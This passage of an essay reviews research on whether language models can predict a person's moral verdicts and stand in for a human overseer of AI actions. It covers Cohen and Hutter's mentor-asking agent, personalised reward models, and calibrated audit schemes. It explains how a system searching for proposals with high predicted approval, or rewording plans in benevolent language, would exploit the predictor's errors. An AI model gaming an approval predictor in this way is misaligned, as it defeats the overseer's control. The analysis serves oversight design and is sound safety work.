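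In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that conversation can have a larger effect. They had people discuss dilemmas with GPT-4o, instructing one version to argue from moral rules (deontology) and another from the best overall consequences (utilitarianism). In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone once more.

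Half of the dilemmas set a harmful act against a greater benefit. In the other half, the harm brings too little benefit to be worthwhile, so both moral theories reject it. Lyu and colleagues used the two halves to calculate separate scores for each person, by a method called process dissociation. Its standard form is

U = share of harms rejected when the benefit is small − share rejected when the benefit is large

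D = share rejected when the benefit is large / (1 − U)

U measures how strongly the consequences affect the person's answers, and D measures how often the person rejects harm when the consequences don't determine the answer. If Luis rejects nine of the ten harms with a small benefit and six of the ten with a large one, U is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and D is 0.6 / (1 − 0.3) = 0.86.

Among people who talked with the rule-based version, the average deontological score rose by about 0.95 of its original standard deviation. Among those who talked with the utilitarian version, the average utilitarian score rose by about 1.1 standard deviations. Two weeks later, 72% of the first increase and 81% of the second remained. In each group, the other score didn't change significantly.

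Lyu and colleagues interpret this persistence to mean that people had internalised the arguments. Memory could partly explain it, since people judged the same 20 dilemmas each time and may have recalled their answers from after the conversation. The first experiment also had no group that judged the dilemmas repeatedly without talking to a model. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included people who had no conversation. Compared with them, people who talked with the rule-based version had deontological scores 0.77 standard deviations higher, and people who talked with the utilitarian version had utilitarian scores 0.67 standard deviations higher.

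After the conversations, participants in the second experiment rated their agreement with 11 policies that had not been discussed, such as compulsory organ donation and legal euthanasia. The rise in deontological scores was associated with lower agreement with ten of the policies, by about 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. These figures estimate only the part of the difference between the groups that is explained by the deontological score, so they are weaker evidence than the changes on the dilemmas. The rise in utilitarian scores was not significantly associated with views on any policy.

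### Predictions that help to make themselves true

A prediction might be self-fulfilling, as Giubilini and colleagues conceded about iSAGE, their proposed moral adviser. The risk is greatest when Dana has not yet made up her mind, because a message such as "You would probably find the speech acceptable, because you value family traditions" also gives her a reason to accept the speech.

Showing people a prediction before they give their verdict can inflate the model's accuracy. If a model is right about 65% of people's verdicts when it keeps its predictions hidden, and a fifth of the people it is wrong about go along with a prediction they see, its accuracy rises by 0.2 × 35 = 7 percentage points, to 72%. In all of these added cases, the model was wrong about what the person would otherwise have said. If the system then adds these verdicts to people's records, it will base later predictions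 partly on its own influence.

In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the models argued for a position on purpose, and the conversations were much longer than a one-line prediction. A bare prediction may well have a smaller effect, but these experiments didn't test one. A researcher can measure the effect by showing the prediction to a random half of the participants. The difference between the halves measures how many verdicts the prediction changed, and the model's accuracy for people who didn't see it is the proper measure of foresight. Separating prediction from influence is harder for the answer a person gives after discussion if they discuss the case with the same model.

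### Do models follow a change in meaning?

A model that predicts people's verdicts has to work on cases that differ from those it was trained on. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025). They took 30 of the moral scenarios for which text-davinci-003 had closely matched people's average ratings and changed a few words, or even one letter, to alter the meaning. In one scenario, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". In the study, 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both. One of the models was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained further on about 10 million human responses from psychological experiments.

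On the original scenarios, the models' ratings correlated with people's averages at 0.97 to 0.99. The table shows what happened after the rewording.

| Rater | Average change in rating | Correlation between original and reworded ratings | Correlation with people on reworded scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | 0.54 | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
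| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.61 |

People rated a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners at 2.60 and a campaign to release rightfully convicted ones at −1.35. GPT-4o-mini rated both almost the same, at 3.86 and 3.81. Schröder and colleagues argue that models learn from sequences of words, so they should generalise to similar text but not necessarily to similar meanings. They conclude that researchers need to check a model against human answers for every new application.

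In 2026, Dillion and colleagues replied that many of the reworded scenarios made little sense, such as one in which someone "rescued a tree from an injured kitten". People found the reworded scenarios more confusing than the originals (an average of 2.70 versus 1.45) and disagreed more about them. Four models, including GPT-5, had errors 1.08 points larger on the reworded scenarios. Adjusting for confusion reduced the difference to 0.63 points. Adjusting for disagreement as well reduced it to 0.44 points, which was no longer statistically significant.

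The difference may still exist. With only 30 pairs of scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining difference ran from −0.21 to 1.08, which includes both zero and the full original difference. Confusion also can't explain errors such as the one about prisoners, since a campaign to release guilty people is easy to understand.

The stronger part of the reply is a new set of 72 rewordings that people found fairly clear. On these, the models' ratings correlated with people's averages at 0.89 to 0.95, compared with 0.97 to 0.98 on the originals, and the models' errors were not significantly larger. Their failure to follow changes in meaning therefore looks less general than the 2025 results suggested. But the new scenarios varied help, harm, intention and the victim's vulnerability, which psychologists already knew to affect moral judgment. They test whether a model can handle new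 sentences about familiar considerations, which is easier than judging a speech by a chatbot that imitates a dead woman. Both studies also compare models with average ratings, so neither shows whether a model can predict how Dana's own verdict would change.

A model can also match people's verdicts while connecting them to different reasons. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), models broadly reproduced people's judgments about acts of disclosure but rated the motives behind those acts as more helpful and less hostile than people did. In four of five models, competitive motives were also less closely related to judgments of a person's character than they were for people. Such a model will predict verdicts well when acts have their usual motives, but it may go wrong in a new case where a familiar act has an unusual motive.

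### What a held-out test can establish

Suppose a model correctly predicts 75% of Dana's verdicts on 300 held-out dilemmas, drawn at random from a large collection. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 300) = 0.025, so its accuracy on the whole collection is probably between 70% and 80%. Because the dilemmas were drawn at random, we can conclude this without knowing how the model works. But the estimate doesn't cover the wedding speech, which wasn't in the collection.

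The test may not distinguish between two models that would make different predictions about the speech. One might have learned that Dana objects when someone overrides another person's stated wishes, and the other that she objects only when the person will suffer from it. If everyone whose wishes are overridden in the 300 dilemmas is alive and would suffer from it, the models make the same predictions and get the same score. After Dana learns that her mother wanted the messages deleted, the first model predicts "unacceptable" and the second may not. More dilemmas of the same kind would make the 75% figure more precise but wouldn't help choose between the models.

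If a share e of future cases lies outside the range of the test, and the model's accuracy within that range is A, its overall accuracy can be anywhere from

(1 − e) × A to (1 − e) × A + e

If A is 75% and one in ten future cases falls outside the range (e = 0.1), overall accuracy is between 67.5% and 77.5%, which may be good enough for some purposes. But if the only case that matters is outside the range, e is 1 and accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Any narrower estimate requires assuming that Dana will judge the new case the same way as the old ones.

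Researchers can partly test this assumption by holding out whole types of dilemma. The new posts in the Reddit experiments came from the same forum as the old ones, so they mostly described similar kinds of quarrel. A harder test would be to train a model on Dana's verdicts about money, work and friendship, and score it on her verdicts about illness or death. Repeating this, leaving out a different type each time, would show how much accuracy usually falls when the subject changes. The results would be better evidence about the wedding speech than those from a random split, though researchers can only leave out types of dilemma they have already thought of.

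## Is this accuracy enough to stand in for an overseer?

An AI system that acts on predicted verdicts will eventually face a decision unlike any its predictor was tested on. Many designs for cautious AI have the system ask a person at that point. Predicting the person's answer instead would save them time, but it would also change what the design can guarantee.

### Asking a mentor when unsure

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) formalizes this arrangement. Its agent learns by acting and receiving rewards between 0 and 1. The agent starts with a large set of world-models, each a hypothesis about which observations and rewards follow from which actions, and updates their probabilities as evidence comes in. A mentor, who may be human, chooses an action whenever the agent asks.

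1. It takes its most probable world-models, one after another, until their combined probability exceeds a number β, such as 0.95.
2. It rates every plan by the lowest expected reward that any of these models gives it. Call the best rating Y.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates X, the reward to expect if the mentor acted that way in that world.
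4. It asks the mentor to choose if X exceeds Y by more than a random positive margin, or if Y is 0. Otherwise it follows its own best-rated plan.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's own plans eventually earn at least as much as the mentor's behaviour would, while the probability of asking falls towards zero. Their safety result covers any event that has never happened before, as long as recognising it doesn't take too much computation. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

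(1 − β) / w

where w is the initial probability of one particular world-model, which matches the real world until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. If w is 1% and β is 0.9999, the bound is 1%.

Before the event, no observation can distinguish this gloomy model from the true one, so if β is close enough to 1, the gloomy model probably stays among those the agent considers. Any plan that would cause the event right away then gets a rating of 0. The agent picks a different plan or, if every plan is rated 0, asks the mentor, and nobody has to describe the event in advance for this to happen.

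As *Safety cases for Pessimism* points out, the guarantee can leave an agent unable to act when there is a plausible account of how each available action ends badly, though evidence that some actions have turned out fine can let it act. Except in very simple worlds, Cohen and Hutter's agent also needs more computation than any real machine could supply, so it is a model for practical designs rather than a practical design itself.

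### What changes when a prediction replaces the question

The proofs assume that the real world is among the agent's world-models and, for the results about performance, that the mentor's actual behaviour is among its mentor-models. The mentor can be inconsistent, since it may choose partly at random, but it must actually answer when asked. The agent uses its mentor-models only to decide whether to ask, and when it asks, the actual mentor chooses the action.

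The safety result does not cover those choices, because the mentor can still cause an unprecedented event. It therefore rules out a catastrophe only to the extent that the mentor would not cause one.

Suppose a language model that predicts Dana's choices replaces her as the mentor. The theorem can still hold, because a mentor may be a computer program, but the exception now covers the model's choices instead of Dana's. Cohen and Hutter also show that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that its mentor would never take. With the model as mentor, this result limits the agent to actions the model might take, including any that Dana would never take.

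The agent always asks when every plan has a rating of 0, which is most likely in unfamiliar situations. Dana's past answers are least informative then, and she may not have formed a verdict yet. The agent asks less often over time, so predictions would save the most work early on, when the record of her answers is shortest. The agent also updates its mentor-models only on actions that the mentor really chose, so if it treated predictions as her answers, it would be learning about Dana from its own guesses.

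An overseer who approves or refuses proposals offers weaker protection than a mentor who chooses actions. Cohen and Hutter note that a person may fail to recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the sequence is too complex for that person ever to carry out by accident. Dana might approve such a plan because it looks harmless, and a perfect prediction of her verdict would repeat her mistake.

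### Predicting individual evaluators of AI outputs

The closest evidence on overseers comes from people who compare chatbot replies. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators. Twenty-one people judged which of two replies was more harmless, and 21 judged which was more helpful; ten people did both tasks. They could always answer "neutral." Each person judged 100 pairs per task, of which 40 could serve as examples in the prompt and 60 were held out.

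The researchers gave one to eight examples to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier, all from 2024 or 2025. Some prompts also included the annotator's spoken explanations, a log of their clicks and viewing times, or both. These choices made 64 versions of the method. The table shows accuracy on the three possible answers. I calculated the fourth row from the differences the study reports.

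| Predictor | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Models without examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Models with the person's examples, average of 64 versions | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| The person's own most common answer | 49.9% | 46.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight explained examples | 58.1% | 55.8% |

Accuracy for individual annotators, averaged over the versions, ranged from 37.5% to 56.5% on harmlessness and from 38.6% to 65.5% on helpfulness. The average did not significantly beat the per-person majority baseline on either task. Some versions were poor, and the version in the last row is eight or nine points above the baseline. But the researchers chose it after scoring all 64 on the same held-out judgments, which favours whichever version was lucky, and they don't report a test of it against this baseline.

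The examples did convey something about the individual. Predictions were 2.8 points more accurate on harmlessness, and 4.4 points on helpfulness, when the prompt contained the person's own examples rather than other annotators'. Adding explanations raised accuracy further, while adding the click logs tended to lower it.

An overseer's unusual verdicts matter most here, because a predictor of the popular answer will miss them. Three annotators labeled each pair, and an annotator disagreed with the majority label in 20% of cases on harmlessness and 23% on helpfulness. In these cases, the models predicted the annotator's exact answer 36.7% and 36.0% of the time, respectively. Guessing at random among the three answers would score 33%, though always predicting the majority label would score zero, as He and colleagues stress.

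The better evidence is that when both the model and the person departed from the majority, they chose the same alternative about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even this could partly come from the models picking up that a person often answers "neutral". The models were also poor at predicting when a person would depart from the majority. On harmlessness, the reported figures imply that the models departed from the majority in about 60% of the cases where the person did and 48% of the cases where the person did not. The person therefore departed in only about 24% of the cases where the models did, barely more than the 20% expected by chance.

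The annotators answered "neutral" 44% of the time on harmlessness and 31% on helpfulness, while the models did so at most 4% of the time without examples. The examples narrowed this gap but didn't close it. A system that relied on such a model to predict when its overseer would hesitate would miss most of those cases. He and colleagues conclude that the method complements judges based on consensus and doesn't replace them.

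### Reward models for one person

AI developers already use predictions in place of human judgments during training. A reward model scores each reply, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that people prefer one reply to the other, much as in the kidney studies' model of paired choices. Developers usually fit one reward model to many people's pooled preferences, though recent studies have tried to fit one to each person.

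In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) had a language model infer a description of each user from their past choices between replies. They tested it on users from two chatbot datasets, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, keeping comparisons on which automated judges disagreed. A pooled reward model based on Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, correctly predicted 71.5% of the Chatbot Arena choices and 63.5% of the PRISM choices. Adding the personal descriptions raised these figures to 72.2% and 64.0%, differences well within the margin of error.

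Personal information helped more when the researchers prompted Llama 3.3 70B without training it on preferences. Its accuracy rose from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.8% on PRISM, mainly because of examples of the user's choices. Demographics did not improve its accuracy on PRISM. Dong, Hu and Collier had likewise found in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* that models given a description of a person agreed poorly with that person's own labels.

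*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to adjust a shared reward model quickly to a new user. On PRISM, the pooled model was right 64.4% of the time and the best personal version 65.3%. On choices between summaries of Reddit posts, with up to 100 training examples per person, the figures were 67.8% and 69.6%. These gains are statistically reliable but small.

One version of the method was right only about 38% of the time for the tenth of PRISM users it predicted worst. That is worse than a coin flip, and a concern for anyone whose overseer might be in that tenth. Chance could explain much of the low score, though, because the average user had only about three conversations in the test. If everyone's true accuracy were 65% and each person had ten test comparisons, the worst tenth would still score about 37%.

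### When most proposals deserve refusal

Suppose Dana oversees a system that proposes 1,000 actions, and she would approve 100 of them. A predictor correctly predicts her verdict on 90% of the proposals she would approve and 90% of those she would refuse. It predicts approval for 90 of the 100 she would approve, but also for 90 of the 900 she would refuse, so half of its 180 predicted approvals are wrong.

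At 75% on both kinds, which is closer to the better results for individuals, the predictor finds 75 of the approvals and adds 225 false ones. Three quarters of its 300 predicted approvals are wrong. More generally, if a share b of proposals deserves approval and the predictor is right about a share s of both kinds, the share of predicted approvals that are correct is

s × b / (s × b + (1 − s) × (1 − b))

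The result depends heavily on b. If Dana would approve 900 of the 1,000 proposals, the 90% predictor predicts approval for 820, and only ten of those predictions are wrong. An assistant that files receipts and schedules meetings may have its proposals approved this often, but the same test accuracy would be far less reassuring for a system that proposes many risky actions, because Dana would reject more of them.

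The predictor can also require stronger evidence before predicting approval. Suppose it then predicts approval for only 50 of the 100 acceptable proposals and 18 of the 900 unacceptable ones. About a quarter of its predicted approvals are now wrong instead of half, but it misses half of the acceptable proposals.

### Searching for approval

These calculations assume that the system's proposals don't depend on the predictor. If the system searches for actions with a high predicted chance of approval, it selects for the predictor's mistakes as well as for actions Dana would approve.

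Suppose one possible action in 1,000 has some feature that makes the predictor put the chance of Dana's approval near 100%, even though Dana would refuse. A random test of 300 actions has a 26% chance of including at least one such action, and these actions lower the predictor's measured accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point on average. A system that scores 5,000 actions has a 99% chance of scoring at least one. If no acceptable action scores higher, the system will choose an action Dana would refuse, even if the predictor is right about 99.9% of random actions.

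The same happens without such extreme errors. Write the predictor's score for an action as

S = T + E

where T is how acceptable Dana would find the action and E is the predictor's error. If T and E are independent, follow bell curves with the same spread and average zero, then on average half of any score above zero is error. The best of 100 actions has an expected score of about 3.5 standard deviations of T, of which about 1.8 are error. On a randomly chosen action, the average error is zero. In this example, searching still finds better actions, only not as good as they look. If very large errors are more common than very good actions, searching harder can make the result worse.

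GPT-4o-mini gave a high rating to a campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners, one of the reworded scenarios from Schröder and colleagues. Results like this suggest that a system that tried many descriptions of its plans might find familiar, benevolent wording that raises the predicted ratings, and would be rewarded for using it.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. Each test pairs a reply that meets a user's own criteria with one that violates them, and the best existing reward models picked the right reply about 76% of the time. Compared with earlier benchmarks, its scores also tracked more closely how well reward models guided two kinds of optimisation, choosing the best of several replies and further training. So tests differ in how well they predict a reward model's usefulness once something optimises against it. The study doesn't measure how many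 of a predictor's mistakes about an overseer would be found by a search.

A system could also search for proposals that Dana would approve by mistake, but she would have to read each one and might notice that something was wrong, whereas the system can try thousands of actions on a predictor in private. One precaution is to keep the predictor's scores out of planning and use them only afterwards, to decide which finished proposals she needs to see. Another is to require several predictors to agree, similar to Cohen and Hutter's worst-case rule. If three predictors that are each 90% accurate made unrelated mistakes, they would all wrongly approve only about one of the 900 bad proposals. But if they shared half of their mistakes because they learned from similar text, 45 bad proposals would get past all three, and a search could find those.

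### Predicting some verdicts and asking about the rest

The safest use of a predictor in the 1,000-proposal example is to let it refuse proposals but not approve them. The 90% predictor would refuse 820 proposals, and Dana would judge the other 180 herself. She would face 82% fewer questions, and nothing would happen without her actual approval, but ten of the 100 good proposals would be lost. Even the 75% predictor would spare her 70% of the questions, though it would lose 25 good proposals. This arrangement works poorly where doing nothing is dangerous, and it saves little if most proposals are acceptable.

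In that last case, any reduction in Dana's work has to come from predicted approvals. The system could act on confident predictions, ask Dana about the rest, and have her check a random sample of the predicted verdicts. This requires calibration, meaning that 95% of the predictions made with 95% confidence are correct. Suppose a calibrated predictor is 99% confident about 400 of 1,000 proposals, 95% confident about 200, 80% confident about 200 and 60% confident about 200.

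| Lowest confidence at which the system predicts | Questions saved | Wrong predictions | Extra questions saved per extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 400 | 4 | 100 |
| 95% | 600 | 14 | 20 |
| 80% | 800 | 54 | 5 |
| 60% | 1,000 | 134 | 2.5 |

Where to stop depends on how bad an error is. If a question costs Dana c and a wrong prediction costs L, and her own answer counts as correct, predicting is worthwhile only if

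1 − confidence < c / L

If a mistake is as bad as asking ten questions, the system should rely on its prediction at 95% confidence but not at 80%. If a mistake is as bad as asking 50 questions, the system should rely only on predictions in the 99% group. For an irreversible action as bad as asking 100,000 questions, the predictor would need to be 99.999% confident, and nobody could collect enough of Dana's verdicts to check whether that confidence was justified.

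Even 99% accuracy takes many reviews to confirm. If Dana reviews n randomly chosen predictions and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/n, so she needs about 300 error-free reviews to establish that it is below 1%. Reviewing 300 predictions would use up most of the time saved in a group of 400, but less than 1% of the time saved in a group of 40,000, as long as neither the predictor nor the kind of proposal changes. A developer can't replace this check by asking the model how sure it is, because language models' stated confidence has been a poor guide to their errors.

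The average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose the 99% group consists of 380 routine payments, which the predictor always gets right, and 20 requests for private data, which it gets right 80% of the time. The group as a whole is perfectly calibrated, but all four errors concern private data. Dana should therefore check sensitive kinds of proposal separately and more often.

The checks are informative only if they are drawn from the proposals the system actually makes, after any search, and if Dana gives her verdict before she sees the prediction. With a random sample, she can also correct overall statistics. If the predicted approval rate is 60%, but she approves eight percentage points fewer of the sampled proposals than predicted, a better estimate is 52%. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan et al., 2026) addresses the harder case in which the human ratings come from a biased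 sample, and combines them with imperfect simulated ratings to estimate a system's quality. Such methods correct an average, but they can't show which individual approvals were wrong.

### The costs of asking

An overseer's real answers are not perfectly reliable either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons between AI replies after three days and preferred the same reply only 68.0% of the time. Slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers used only strong ones to test models. With 68% agreement, the noise ceiling (the highest accuracy any model could be expected to reach) could be anywhere from 68% to 80%. If the people in the reward-model studies were equally inconsistent, accuracies of 65% to 70% would be closer to the ceiling than they look.

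Choosing more reliable overseers may help only to a degree. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much annotators' harm ratings varied within the same theme. Most annotators were more consistent than chance, but they didn't divide into a reliable group and an unreliable one that a developer could exclude. Repeated questions can still show how consistent a particular overseer is. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of which actions people want from a robot, repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios for this purpose and gives more weight to participants who answer them consistently.

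An overseer's inconsistency strengthens the case for prediction in one respect. If Dana is equally consistent on every proposal and a predictor's mistakes are unrelated to her lapses, a normalised accuracy above 1 means the predictor identifies her usual verdict more often than she gives it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored somewhat lower, at 0.92 on survey questions. But when Dana departs from her usual verdict because she has noticed something new about a proposal, she is doing the job an overseer is needed for.

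Fatigue could matter more than random inconsistency. Suppose Dana would refuse 100 of 1,000 proposals if she read them all carefully, but she gets tired and wrongly approves 15 of those 100. If a predictor handles the 600 clearest cases, it might wrongly approve eight while Dana, reading the other 400, wrongly approves three, for a total of 11. But if the system searches for proposals the predictor will approve, and this doubles the predictor's wrong approvals to 16, the total is 19, which is worse than the 15 Dana would have made by reading everything herself.

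The realistic outcome depends on how quickly an overseer's judgment worsens as the number of questions grows and on how many of the predictor's mistakes a search finds. He et al. list annotators' fatigue and consistency over time among the things they did not measure. An experiment could settle much of this. It would give some overseers every proposal and others only the uncertain ones, then compare both groups' decisions with the verdicts the same people reach when they have plenty of time.
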